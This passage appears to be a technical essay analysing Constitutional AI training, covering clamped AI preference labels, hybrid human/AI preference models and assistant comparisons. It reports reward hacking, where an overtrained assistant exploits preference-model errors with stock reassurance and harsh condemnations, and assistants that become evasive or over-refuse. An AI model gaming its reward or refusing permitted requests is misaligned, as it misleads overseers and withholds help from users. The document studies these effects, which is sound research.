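| 1 (hard label) | none, the gap keeps growing | 0.50 |

Clamping a label of 0.99 to 0.6 makes the target gap 11 times smaller and the initial gradient almost five times smaller. It also reverses the gradient on pairs that the preference model already separates widely. At a gap of 1.386, a hard label still widens the gap with a gradient of 0.2, while a label of 0.6 narrows it with a gradient of the same size.

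This probably explains why clamping made responses less extreme. Suppose a feedback model compares three refusals to someone who wants to shoplift: one mild, one stern, and one that condemns the person at length. If its reasoning leads it to favor the sterner refusal in every pair with a probability of 0.99, and training includes all three pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when each refusal scores about 3.9 above the next milder one. The condemnation then scores 7.8 above the mild refusal. With all three labels clamped to 0.6, each refusal scores only 0.27 above the next milder one, and the gap between the condemnation and the mild refusal falls to 0.54. The condemnation still gets more reward than the mild refusal, but the difference is about 14 times smaller, so other things that affect the score have more influence.

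The clamp can't correct a bad preference, because the same response gets the higher label before and after clamping. If the feedback model favors responses with reassuring phrases, the assistant will still learn to use them. Stock reassurance is common in the sample answers that Bai and colleagues printed, which come from an assistant trained on clamped labels. Its reply to a question about stealing from a grocery store ends with "I'm here to support you however I can." Nearly the same words appear in its replies to someone with a violent husband and to someone who asks whether Asians can be trusted.

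### What the clamp discards

Clamping changes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.99 to 0.6 and leaves 0.55 unchanged. After chain-of-thought reasoning, nearly all the probabilities lie outside the 0.4 to 0.6 range, so nearly every label is exactly 0.4 or 0.6 and shows only which response the model preferred.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) makes a similar point about judges that decide whether a model's answer is correct. Recording only a yes or a no reduces the judge's probabilities to one bit, creates many ties, and discards most of the information that could rank the answers.

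A clamp does more harm when the differences it removes are meaningful. After reasoning, the difference between 0.99 and 0.999996 may reflect little more than how plainly the text named the winner. Wang and colleagues tested this indirectly. They had judges reason about each pair in both orders, then decided the winner either from the most likely verdict in each order or from the averaged probabilities. On RewardBench, using the probabilities raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68.9 to 74.2 percent, but raised GPT-4o's only from 88.4 to 88.6. GPT-4o's probabilities contained hardly any additional useful information after reasoning, but the smaller judge's still did, and a tight clamp would have removed most of it.

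Some information about degree can also return through repetition. Suppose the dataset contains many similar pairs, and the feedback model's reasoning favors A in a share q of them. The average clamped label is 0.4 + 0.2q, and the gap with the lowest loss is close to

gap ≈ 0.8 · (q − 0.5)

Without the clamp, the gap would be log(q / (1 − q)).

| Share of verdicts for A | Gap without clamp | Gap with clamp |
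|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.40 |

The clamp keeps the order of these gaps but changes their proportions. Without a clamp, moving from 90 to 99 percent agreement more than doubles the gap. With one, the same move increases it by only a quarter. This seems to me the best argument for clamping, although Bai and colleagues don't make it. An assistant gains little by turning a response that usually wins into one that almost always wins, and pursuing that small gain probably produces the exaggerated responses.

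The clamped labels are much too close to one half to be estimates of the feedback model's accuracy. If its verdicts were right on 72 percent of a group of similar pairs, a calibrated label would be 0.72 and the gap 0.94, whereas the clamped labels would average 0.544, for a gap of 0.18. Clamping allows for the model's mistakes a second time, because the wrong verdicts already pull the average label toward one half.

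### Label smoothing, temperature and averaging

Clamping is one of several ways to soften an overconfident label. The table shows what three of them do to the same probabilities.

| Original probability | Clamp to 0.4–0.6 | Label smoothing | Temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.999996 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

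Label smoothing is an old technique that averages each label with 0.5. The column above gives 80 percent of the weight to 0.5 and 20 percent to the original label, or 0.5 + 0.2 · (p − 0.5), which turns a hard label of 1 into 0.6. Clamping and smoothing have almost the same effect on labels that are already close to 0 or 1. They differ on the few pairs whose labels remain uncertain after the reasoning. Smoothing moves a label of 0.55 to 0.51, while clamping leaves it unchanged, which is preferable if that uncertainty is worth keeping.

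Unlike a clamp, a temperature never gives two different probabilities the same label. But the temperature of 2.5 that fixed most of the miscalibration in Anthropic's earlier assistant would be far too weak here. It would lower GPT-4o's probability of 0.999996, given above, only to about 0.99. Lowering it to 0.6 would take a temperature of about 31. A temperature also rescales P(A | r), the chance of a letter after one particular argument. If that probability mostly reflects how clearly the argument ended, rescaling it doesn't recover the chance that the argument would have gone the other way.

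Averaging over several chains of thought estimates P(A) itself. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't get proper soft labels after reasoning without sampling several times for each label. They averaged five samples when testing judges on the HHH comparisons, but they don't describe training an assistant on averaged labels. Five samples for each of the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons would have meant generating about 914,000 chains of thought.

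Five samples also give only a rough estimate. If the true value of P(A) is 0.7, the typical error is about 0.20 with five samples, 0.11 with 16 and 0.06 with 64. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of how to evaluate answers to research-level mathematics, averaged 64 judgments of each solution for two of its judges. The resulting rankings barely changed when the team reworded the prompt, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. Taking 64 samples for each of Anthropic's comparisons would have meant generating 11.7 million arguments.

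Averaging labels over many sampled arguments might not have prevented the extreme responses. Using a single sampled argument, like drawing one principle at random, adds noise but doesn't change the average target. If the feedback model would argue for the sterner refusal all 64 times, the averaged label would still be close to 1, whereas the clamp would lower it to 0.6.

When averaging sampled arguments lowered their labeler's agreement with people, Lee and colleagues read the arguments to find out why. They found no common pattern but give one example. Two summaries described a post about adopted kittens, and only the first mentioned that the kittens had been diagnosed with giardia, a parasite. At the highest level of randomness, the labeler's argument wrongly credited the second summary with including the diagnosis. The drop in agreement is a reason to doubt sampled arguments, but it was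 measured only on summaries and without regard to how confident the labels were, so it doesn't show whether averaged probabilities would make better training targets for harmlessness.

Asking about each pair in both orders captures some of the labeler's uncertainty with less computation. When Lee and colleagues' largest labeler reasoned about summaries, it chose the same position in both orders for 18 percent of pairs, which means it preferred a different summary after they swapped the order. If each answer has a probability near 0 or 1, averaging the two gives those pairs a label near one half and requires one extra question per pair. The other 82 percent would keep their extreme labels.

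### Did reasoning help?

In Bai and colleagues' crowdworker comparisons, the assistant trained on clamped chain-of-thought labels seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than one trained on ordinary soft labels. This difference can't be attributed to the reasoning, because the labeler, the question format, the worked examples and the range of the labels all changed at the same time. The clamp alone could have affected the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, because it changes how much weight the AI labels carry relative to the human ones. Training on soft labels from the pretrained model, clamped to the same range, would have been a useful control.

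Lee and colleagues used the same labeler throughout, which makes their results easier to interpret. In prompts without worked examples, asking for reasoning raised agreement on harmlessness by about one point when the instructions were short and not at all when they were detailed. They chose a prompt with two worked examples and no reasoning to label the data for their harmlessness assistant.

Lee and colleagues also trained two summarizing models on labels from different prompts. One prompt gave detailed instructions and asked for reasoning, and the other gave short instructions and asked for an immediate answer. The labels made with reasoning matched human preferences slightly more often, 78.0 percent of the time compared with 76.1 percent. But the reward model trained on them was less accurate at predicting human choices, at 74.2 percent compared with 77.9 percent. People preferred the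 summaries from the model trained with that reward model by 59 percent to 41 percent, or 55 to 45 after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect how useful it is in training. They cautioned that they had compared only two trained models, and that the instructions had changed along with the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit depends on the judge. The table shows each judge's accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs when it chose between two responses and the team used its probabilities.

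| Judge | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 74.2 | 55.5 |

Reasoning helped the three small judges and hurt the strong one. Wang and colleagues think weighing two responses at once is hard for a small model, so it gains more from reasoning than it loses from having less information in its probabilities. When the judges gave numerical scores instead of picking a winner, they did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

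These results are compatible with the 2022 finding that reasoning helped Anthropic's larger models on the HHH comparisons. Those models were weak compared with GPT-4o. Reasoning may help only models that are large enough to write a sensible argument but not so capable that they judge equally well without one. If so, developers who use current assistants as labelers have less to gain from asking for reasoning than Anthropic did.

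*Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study of models that detect unsafe content and made-up facts, reports that reasoning improves overall accuracy but can reduce the share of bad cases a detector catches when the threshold allows very few false alarms. This may be partly because a strict threshold requires scores that separate a clear case from a fairly clear one, and sharpened probabilities do this poorly. A preference model trained on AI labels needs the same kind of graded information.

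### Do the written reasons explain the verdict?

Bai and colleagues hoped that written reasoning would make the feedback model's decisions easier to inspect, and it partly does. The letter follows almost automatically from the argument, so a reader can look up the text that produced the label. It is less clear whether the considerations in the argument determined its conclusion.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested something similar in language models that check factual claims. The models could rule that the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, was insufficient or was conflicting. The prompt explained in detail when to use the "conflicting" verdict and included three examples. On 150 claims that the dataset classed as conflicting, four current models still ruled that the evidence supported or refuted the claim 21 to 48 percent of the time.

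One such claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges ruled the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu then asked the judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence on each claim pointed both ways. Two of them gave usable results. Those two answered yes in about two-thirds of the cases where they had wrongly taken a side, and in fewer than 12 percent of the cases where taking a side was correct. They could often detect the conflict, but it hadn't affected their verdicts. Xu did not have the dataset's "conflicting" labels independently checked, so the exact rates are uncertain.

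The handwritten essay example in Constitutional AI has the same structure. The reasoning is that the outlines are about equally good, but the verdict is simply B. Letting the feedback model declare a tie would catch some close pairs, but Xu's results suggest that the model would use the option too rarely. A developer could instead have another model read each argument and estimate how close the comparison was. An argument that the responses are "roughly comparable in quality" would then produce a label near one half, and an argument that one response is clearly dangerous would produce a higher one. The 40 to 60 percent clamp gives both pairs the same label.

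## Combining AI harmlessness labels with human helpfulness labels

Bai and colleagues trained the preference model in Constitutional AI on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with AI labels (57 percent of the total) and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons with human labels (43 percent). They called it a hybrid human/AI preference model. It gives each response a single score, whether the prompt is a request for help or an attempt to provoke harm.

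The two sets of comparisons use different prompts. People wrote all the helpfulness prompts. Of the red-team prompts used for harmlessness, crowdworkers wrote 42,496 in Anthropic's earlier experiments, and a pretrained model generated the other 140,335 after seeing a few examples. The feedback model labeled one set and people labeled the other, so the data contain no pairs labeled by both that could be used to compare their judgments.

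In April 2022, Bai and colleagues reported about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, all labeled by humans. Harmlessness comparisons became the larger share once a model could label them.

### The training recipe

In April, Bai and colleagues trained their preference models in three phases. They began with ordinary language-model pretraining. They then trained on public comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate, and finally on the crowdworkers' comparisons at a hundredth of the pretraining rate. They went through the data once in each phase to limit overfitting. They also added a special token at the end of every conversation, where the model outputs its score.

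For the hybrid model, the main text of the December paper says only that Bai and colleagues followed this process. It doesn't give the preference model's learning rate or batch size, mention any weighting between the two kinds of comparison, or report how accurately the finished model predicted each kind of label. Those accuracies would have shown whether one kind dominated.

The weighting might matter, because the April team had found that equal weights weren't the best choice for their data. They tried the loss

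total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss

with λ set to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The average of the two accuracies was higher at 2 or 3 than at the default of 1. Most of their experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If λ multiplies the loss of each comparison, a value of 3 gives harmlessness 58 percent of the total weight, almost exactly its share of the December data. So the December proportions look reasonable even without any extra weighting, at least if an AI label has as much effect on training as a human one. A clamped AI label probably has less.

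### One score for two standards

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Response A names the combinations and the gas each produces, while Response B only warns against mixing any cleaning products. A worker judging helpfulness would probably choose A, but a feedback model judging harmlessness might choose B. The preference model gives each response a single score for both qualities, so it has to rank one above the other.

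If the preference model couldn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt, it would have to average their labels. Suppose, for example, that a dataset held many copies of this pair, 43 percent with human labels and 57 percent with AI labels. Workers choose A in 80 percent of their copies, and the feedback model always favors B. With the AI labels for A clamped to 0.4, the average label for A is 0.57, and the loss is lowest when A scores 0.28 above B. Without the clamp, the AI labels for A might be 0.01, which would lower the average to about 0.35, and B would score 0.64 above A.

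The clamp therefore determines which response is preferred in this example. It can't reverse a preference when the labels all come from the AI, but it can when the average also includes human labels that favor the other response.

The prompt usually contains more information than this. Someone who says they are about to clean the bathroom is probably asking for safety reasons, while someone who has spent the conversation complaining about a roommate may not be. The preference model receives the whole conversation, so it can learn to score A higher in the first case and B higher in the second. Bai and colleagues suggested that their preference models may do roughly this by first classifying the prompt and then applying the matching standard.

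Some indirect evidence suggests that large preference models can separate reasonable requests from harmful ones. Larger preference models were less sensitive to the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data, as one would expect if they were better at making this distinction. In another experiment, the team measured how far a prompt's internal representation in a 52-billion-parameter model lay from those of the helpfulness prompts. A random red-team prompt lay farther away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85 percent of the time, even though the team fitted the measure without any harmful examples. With ten harmful examples, the figure rose to 94 percent. A large model therefore has the information it needs to separate most prompts, although this doesn't prove that a preference model uses it.

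The cleaning question is hard because it could belong to either set. For prompts like this, the result depends on how many similar comparisons each set contains and how strongly each label affects the score.

### How much each kind of label counts

Bai and colleagues did not measure the relative influence of human and AI labels, but the loss function allows a rough estimate, assuming every comparison has the same weight.

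When the two responses have equal scores, a hard human label gives a gradient of magnitude 0.5, and an AI label clamped to 0.4 or 0.6 gives one of magnitude 0.1. A single human label therefore initially has five times the effect of a clamped AI label.

This overstates the difference, because workers disagree. If seven workers out of ten prefer the more detailed of two answers, seven gradients of 0.5 favor that answer and three favor the other, so the average is 0.2 in favor of the more detailed answer. The table shows how the comparison changes with the level of agreement, assuming that the clamped labels for similar pairs always favor the same response. The last column accounts for there being fewer human labels than AI labels.

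| Workers who prefer the same response | Average gradient per human label | Ratio to one clamped AI label | Ratio for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The 70 percent row is probably the closest, since Bai and colleagues' final preference model predicted workers' choices correctly 67 to 74 percent of the time, depending on which models had written the responses. On that basis, the human labels, though fewer, had about one and a half times the total effect of the clamped AI labels at the start of training. The AI labels aren't perfectly consistent either, since each uses a random principle and a single sampled argument. If they favored the same response in only 90 percent of similar pairs, their average gradient would fall from 0.1 to 0.08.

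Disagreements among workers cancel out only on average. Each human label still shifts the scores by the full amount in one direction or the other, so the human half of the data also contributes most of the noise.

These ratios describe only the start of training, when the model scores both responses equally. Later, if the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, it can approach the best score gap for each, and the average gradients shrink toward zero. The April weighting experiment suggests that large models do this fairly well. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4 points for the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5 points for the 52-billion-parameter model.

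One result seems to conflict with this estimate. If clamping had badly weakened the harmlessness labels, the assistant trained on clamped labels should have been more helpful and less harmless than the one trained on ordinary soft labels, but Bai and colleagues saw a slight difference in the opposite direction. The estimate could still be right, because many of the ordinary soft labels may also have been close to 0.5, in which case the clamped labels would have been no weaker. A histogram of the soft labels would settle the question, but the main text doesn't include one.

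Even a preference model that perfectly separates helpfulness prompts from harmlessness prompts would reward the two qualities by different amounts. A response that 70 percent of workers prefer as more helpful should score about 0.85 above the alternative. A response that the feedback model always prefers as more harmless should score only 0.41 above the alternative, because of clamping. The assistant would then gain more reward from a fairly clear improvement in helpfulness than from an improvement in harmlessness that the feedback model always identifies.

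The mix of prompts used in reinforcement learning also matters. Bai and colleagues added 491,142 generated red-team prompts and 474,300 generated helpfulness prompts, bringing the totals to about 674,000 and 610,000. In April, the team had needed a larger share of helpfulness prompts to keep the assistant from refusing too much. In December, slightly more than half of the prompts were red-team prompts, perhaps because the new labels did less to encourage blanket refusals.

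### What people still supplied

In the abstract, Bai and colleagues say they trained the assistant "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs", with the list of principles as the only human oversight. The first claim holds for the harmlessness comparisons. The second is too strong, and later parts of the paper correct it by mentioning the few-shot examples and the helpfulness labels. People contributed to the training in several ways:

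- Researchers wrote the principles, and rewrote some of them after seeing assistants that were too harsh.
- They also wrote the worked examples in the feedback model's prompt, including the correct choice for each. These choices are human labels in the ordinary sense, although there are only a handful and not all of them concern harm.
- Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 red-team prompts, and prompts like these served as examples for the model that generated the rest. Their ideas of what to attack largely determined which harms the training covered.
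- The human helpfulness labels did more than supply 43 percent of the comparisons. They had already trained the helpful RLHF model, which wrote the revised answers for the supervised stage.
- In the chain-of-thought version, that same helpful RLHF model labeled the harmlessness comparisons, so human preferences had shaped the labeler itself.

The public comparisons used in the April recipe may be another source. If the hybrid model went through the same phases, it first learned from votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. An editor who reverses vandalism has identified a bad piece of text, which is fairly close to labeling it as harmful. The claim about harmful *outputs* still holds, but only because people, rather than a model, wrote that text.

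Crowdworkers also judged harm during testing, making 8,135 comparisons of the assistants' harmlessness and 10,274 of their helpfulness. None of these comparisons went into the training set. But the researchers chose the clamping range and revised the principles by looking at their assistants' outputs, so their own judgments of harm affected the method without appearing in the training data.

Replacing tens of thousands of harmlessness labels with a page of principles and a few examples is still a large reduction in human work. People stopped judging individual pairs for harm and instead chose the criteria the feedback model applied and the prompts it was given.

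Bai and colleagues said that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They left human labels out of the harmlessness data to demonstrate that the technique worked. This was sensible for an experiment, since a mixture would have made it hard to tell which labels had produced the result. The paper therefore provides no evidence that AI labels alone are better than a mixture, and a developer who only wants the best assistant has no reason to copy the restriction.

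*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* states that its aim was to make human supervision more efficient, transparent and targeted, not to remove it entirely. It also warns that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that nobody has observed closely.

### Could AI labels replace the helpfulness labels too?

Bai and colleagues expected that a pretrained model with extensive prompting could learn to be helpful without human feedback, but left this for later work. The human helpfulness labels in the hybrid model also discourage the assistant from refusing. In Anthropic's 2023 experiments with general principles, the assistant trained without these labels became evasive.

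AI labels can also favor presentation over correctness. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, describes an early attempt to use AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, in which GPT-3.5 ranked answers to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more often than the reverse, but found fewer of the trained model's answers satisfactory. The style had improved, but the answers had become less correct. The labeler tended to favor detailed, well-presented answers, and its labels on multiple-choice questions were no better than guessing.

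Their remedy was to divide the labeling into stages. For math and multiple-choice questions, the labeler first compared each answer with a known solution. Every correct answer then ranked above every wrong one, and the labeler compared the reasoning only among the correct ones. Pairs of wrong answers had no effect on training. People checked about 500 pairs in each category and found these accuracies:

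| Type of prompt | Ordinary AI labels | Staged AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Math | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Other tasks | 56.6% | 56.6% |

Li and colleagues changed the procedure only for the first two types. On the 240 test prompts, satisfaction fell by 4.58 percentage points (11 answers) with ordinary AI labels and rose by 2.08 points (5 answers) with the staged ones. A gain of five answers is too small to distinguish from chance, but the improvement in label accuracy is large and convincing.

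The human contribution to their "hybrid" method consists of answer keys, some of which people may have to write. Anthropic's hybrid model instead combines human and AI preference labels. Answer keys help with math but can't show which of two refusals is less harmful.

To build the harmlessness pairs, Li and colleagues ran 14,000 harmful prompts through the model, used GPT-4 to find about 1,000 harmful responses, and had the original model rewrite each one. They labeled the rewrite as the better response. The labels are fairly reliable because one response in each pair is known to be bad, but a preference model learns little from these pairs about choosing between two decent responses.

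GPT-3.5 was a weak judge by current standards, and newer models check mathematical answers far more reliably, so the study is better evidence for a general precaution than for a lasting limit on AI labels. Developers should measure label accuracy separately for each kind of prompt before replacing human labels, because accuracy in the study was 58.6 percent overall but ranged from 48 to 78 percent depending on the kind of prompt.

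### Human and AI labels for the same task

Lee and colleagues tested mixing more directly. They trained one summarizer with a reward model based on both human-labeled comparisons of summaries and comparisons labeled by their large PaLM 2 model, and another with a reward model based on human labels alone.

Evaluators preferred the summarizer trained on both human and AI labels to the starting model 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the summarizer trained on human labels alone. In a direct comparison of the two, they chose the one trained on both kinds of label 48 percent of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. Adding AI labels brought no visible benefit and may have done slight harm.

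This result is plausible for summaries. The AI labeler agreed with people on most pairs, so its labels probably repeated much of what the human data already contained. Where it disagreed, it was often wrong by the evaluators' standard. The reward model trained only on AI labels also predicted human choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels.

The finding has little relevance to Constitutional AI, which uses AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. It also doesn't establish how mixing AI and human labels would affect harmlessness, where the human labels had a known bias toward refusals. AI labels might correct that bias, or human labels might correct the feedback model's consistent mistakes.

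Lee and colleagues suggested two other arrangements but did not test them. A developer could train on AI labels first and then collect human labels on the improved model's responses. Or the developer could use many more AI labels than human ones, since the team estimated that a label costs $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Simply pooling many biased AI labels with a few human labels would let the AI labels dominate. Survey statisticians have long handled this kind of problem with a difference estimator, which uses the small sample to measure the bias in the large one.

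Take a large set of pairs, each with a mild refusal and a stern one. The feedback model prefers the stern refusal in 60 percent of them. People then label a random 1,000 of these pairs and prefer the stern refusal in 45 percent, while the feedback model prefers it in 61 percent of the same 1,000. The estimate of what people would have chosen across the whole set is

60 + (45 − 61) = 44 percent

The same correction works for training a preference model. With the stern refusal as the first response in each pair, the corrected gradient is

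average over all pairs of (sigmoid(s) − AI label) + average over checked pairs of (AI label − human label)

If the AI labels are hard, the second part in this example is 0.61 − 0.45 = 0.16. It is positive, so it reduces the stern refusal's advantage. As long as people check a random sample, the result is right on average, no matter how biased the feedback model is.

The estimate of 44 percent isn't necessarily precise. If the feedback model and the workers agree on 72 percent of pairs, about the level Lee and colleagues found for harmless dialogue, its margin of error is about 3.1 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give practically the same margin, because correcting the AI labels' errors adds about as much uncertainty as their number removes. With 90 percent agreement, the margin would fall to just under 2 points.

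Training a preference model is harder than estimating one percentage, because the labels need to cover many kinds of harmful request. A thousand human labels can't cover them all, so a large number of AI labels should help. If the feedback model's bias is similar across requests, such as a general tendency to prefer stern responses, a small human sample can be used to measure it, and the AI labels can cover the range of requests. If the bias varies by subject, each subject needs its own human sample.

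The correction also moves the preference model toward whatever the human labels favor, so the instructions to the workers matter a great deal. Anthropic's old red-team labels would have brought back the preference for flat refusals. The instructions behind the 8,135 comparisons from the December tests would have been better, because Bai and colleagues told those workers to prefer a response that explains its objection over an evasive one when both are equally harmless. Those comparisons came from live conversations with competing assistants, not from a random sample of the training pairs, but the same instructions would have worked for such a sample.

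## Assistants trained on AI labels compared with assistants trained on human labels

Anthropic's crowdworkers judged the assistant trained on AI harmlessness labels to be less harmful than the one trained on human harmlessness labels. This is the main experimental result of Constitutional AI, and it shows that AI labels can work for harmlessness training. It is much weaker evidence that they work better than human labels, because the two assistants also had different starting points, and the test penalized a habit learned from the human labels. A later experiment at Google kept more of the setup the same and also found better harmlessness results with AI labels, though its measure of harmlessness was crude.

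### The crowdworkers' comparisons

Bai and colleagues compared 24 snapshots, which are copies of the assistants saved at various points in training. Crowdworkers talked with two snapshots at a time and chose between their answers at each turn. The researchers calculated Elo scores from 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness.

From most to least harmless, the order was:

1. RL-CAI, trained with AI harmlessness labels
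2. HH RLHF, trained with human labels for both qualities
3. SL-CAI, the assistant after the supervised stage only
4. Helpful RLHF, trained with human helpfulness labels only

The helpful RLHF model was more helpful than HH RLHF, and SL-CAI was less helpful than either. RL-CAI became more harmless without losing much helpfulness. An assistant can become more harmless just by refusing more, so it is better to compare harmfulness at the same level of helpfulness, and RL-CAI did better on that comparison too.

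Bai and colleagues give the Elo scores only in graphs, but the number of comparisons allows a rough estimate of their precision. If the 8,135 harmlessness comparisons were spread evenly, each snapshot took part in about 680. Its win rate would then have a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or 26 Elo points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several comparisons come from the same conversation. The scores are precise enough to establish large differences between assistants, but not the slight one between RL-CAI with and without chain-of-thought labels.

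### A harmfulness score from 0 to 4

Elo scores only rank assistants against one another, so the highest-scoring assistant could still be quite harmful. Bai and colleagues therefore added an absolute measure. In Anthropic's earlier red-teaming experiments, each worker had talked to a single model and then rated, from 0 to 4, how far they had succeeded in making it say something harmful. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict this rating from the full conversation. For each snapshot of an assistant, they used this model to score 256 responses to each of 64 handpicked red-team prompts that they had kept out of training.

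By this measure, the helpful RLHF model became more harmful during training, while HH RLHF and both versions of RL-CAI became less harmful. The large number of responses makes the averages precise for these 64 prompts, but 64 prompts can't represent every kind of harmful request. Bai and colleagues also warned that the scores may not be well calibrated, because different workers may have used the scale differently.

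The HH RLHF model's Elo score for harmlessness fell late in training even though its absolute score was improving, probably because the model was becoming more evasive. A worker who got only "I can't answer that" had failed to provoke the model and would give an absolute rating near 0, the harmless end of the scale. In the Elo comparisons, Bai and colleagues told workers that when both answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the answer that explained the model's objection, so evasive answers would have lowered the Elo score.

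### What happens when training goes on too long

RL-CAI also developed problems when Bai and colleagues trained it for too long. It became overly harsh toward people who made harmful requests, or added stock comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers. In one sample, someone asks whether white people are superior to other races. The assistant clearly rejects the idea, then tells the questioner, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

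Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The preference model's score only estimates how good a response is. Early in training, the assistant can raise its score by improving its responses, for instance by no longer helping with burglaries. Once most responses are acceptable, exploiting the preference model's errors may be the easiest way left to raise the score.

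A small error is enough. Suppose a comforting phrase adds b to the score of any response and makes no other difference. If training maximizes the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible assistant under that objective has

new odds of using the phrase = old odds · e^(b/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model uses the phrase in 1 percent of its responses and b is 0.2, the final frequency depends heavily on β:

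| Penalty strength β | Share of responses with the phrase |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.02 | over 99% |

Anthropic used a very small penalty, so an assistant that fully optimized the score would use such a phrase almost everywhere. In practice, training stops before this happens, so the length of training matters a great deal. Clamped labels make b smaller, which slows the phrase's spread, but a phrase with even a small advantage will spread if training continues.

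This can happen even if the feedback model's choices were reasonable, since kind words are appropriate for someone in distress. The error arises when the preference model also scores answers higher for using them with people who aren't in distress.

Human labels don't prevent this problem. The April 2022 assistants, trained on human labels, recommended therapy to users who were merely displeased. Lee and colleagues' summarizing models often added meaningless periods and spaces, whether trained on human or AI labels, and the researchers had to remove these before evaluation. Several summaries from the model trained on AI labels also ended with "How do I get over this?", although that question wasn't in the original posts. The labels affect which habit an assistant develops, but optimizing any imperfect score for long enough is likely to produce a habit of this kind.

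### Were the AI labels responsible?

Reinforcement learning made RL-CAI significantly more harmless than SL-CAI, the model it started from. The preference model used in this training had no human harmlessness labels, so the AI labels almost certainly account for much of the improvement. The comparison with HH RLHF is harder to interpret.

The biggest problem with the comparison is that workers were told to prefer non-evasive answers. The human harmlessness labels were collected when Anthropic's earlier instructions led workers to favor refusals, so HH RLHF was trained on one standard of harmlessness and tested on another. Suppose RL-CAI and HH RLHF are equally harmless, but in 30 percent of comparisons HH RLHF is evasive and RL-CAI isn't. If workers follow the instruction in those cases and choose at random in the rest, RL-CAI wins 65 percent of the time, a lead of about 108 Elo points.

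Bai and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They think the new instruction lowered HH RLHF's scores and raised the helpful RLHF model's, which would explain why the two were much closer in harmlessness than in April. The instruction was reasonable, because Anthropic wanted an assistant that explains its objections. The test shows that RL-CAI was closer to what Anthropic wanted in December 2022, but it doesn't show what human labelers could have achieved with the same instructions.

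There were other differences:

- The RLHF models began reinforcement learning as pretrained language models, while RL-CAI began as SL-CAI, which had already learned to decline politely. SL-CAI was less harmless than the finished HH RLHF model, so this head start can't be the whole explanation. It could still have helped, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce good refusals that the assistant sometimes produces.
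- The AI labels compared pairs of answers from SL-CAI. The human labels compared answers from older models and included few good refusals.
- Anthropic recruited the original labelers mainly through Upwork and Mechanical Turk, but the workers who judged the finished assistants came from another company, Surge AI. The two groups may have had different ideas of harm.

Bai and colleagues used the same training prompts and settings for all the reinforcement learning runs, so RL-CAI's advantage didn't come from training on more red-team prompts.

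For a fair test, the researchers could have had crowdworkers label the same SL-CAI pairs under the December instructions, then trained a second assistant from SL-CAI on those labels. This would have been expensive but simple. Without it, better instructions and better pairs of answers could explain as much of RL-CAI's lead as the switch to an AI labeler. AI labels also don't guarantee an open, explanatory style, since the "good for humanity" assistant trained on AI labels alone became evasive.

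### Google's more direct comparison

Lee and colleagues pointed out that the 2022 experiment had not directly compared human and AI feedback, and ran an experiment that did. They had a language model relabel pairs of responses that humans had already labeled. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each reward model to train an assistant from the same starting model with the same algorithm.

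The assistants and the reward models both started from the extra-small PaLM 2, which was much smaller than the labeler. For dialogue, the starting model was an instruction-tuned version. Anthropic's human comparisons supplied more than 40,000 training examples each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Three people rated each response in the final evaluation.

Lee and colleagues had evaluators rate each response separately as harmless or harmful, rather than pick a winner, because many responses were equally safe. The share of harmless responses was 64 percent for the starting model, 76 percent for the assistant trained on human labels and 88 percent for the one trained on AI labels. So the assistant trained on AI labels gave half as many harmful responses as the one trained on human labels, and the difference was statistically significant. Estimating the rates for responses of equal length widened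 the gap slightly, to 91 percent against 78.

On the other two tasks there was practically no difference. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first model named.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, length-corrected |
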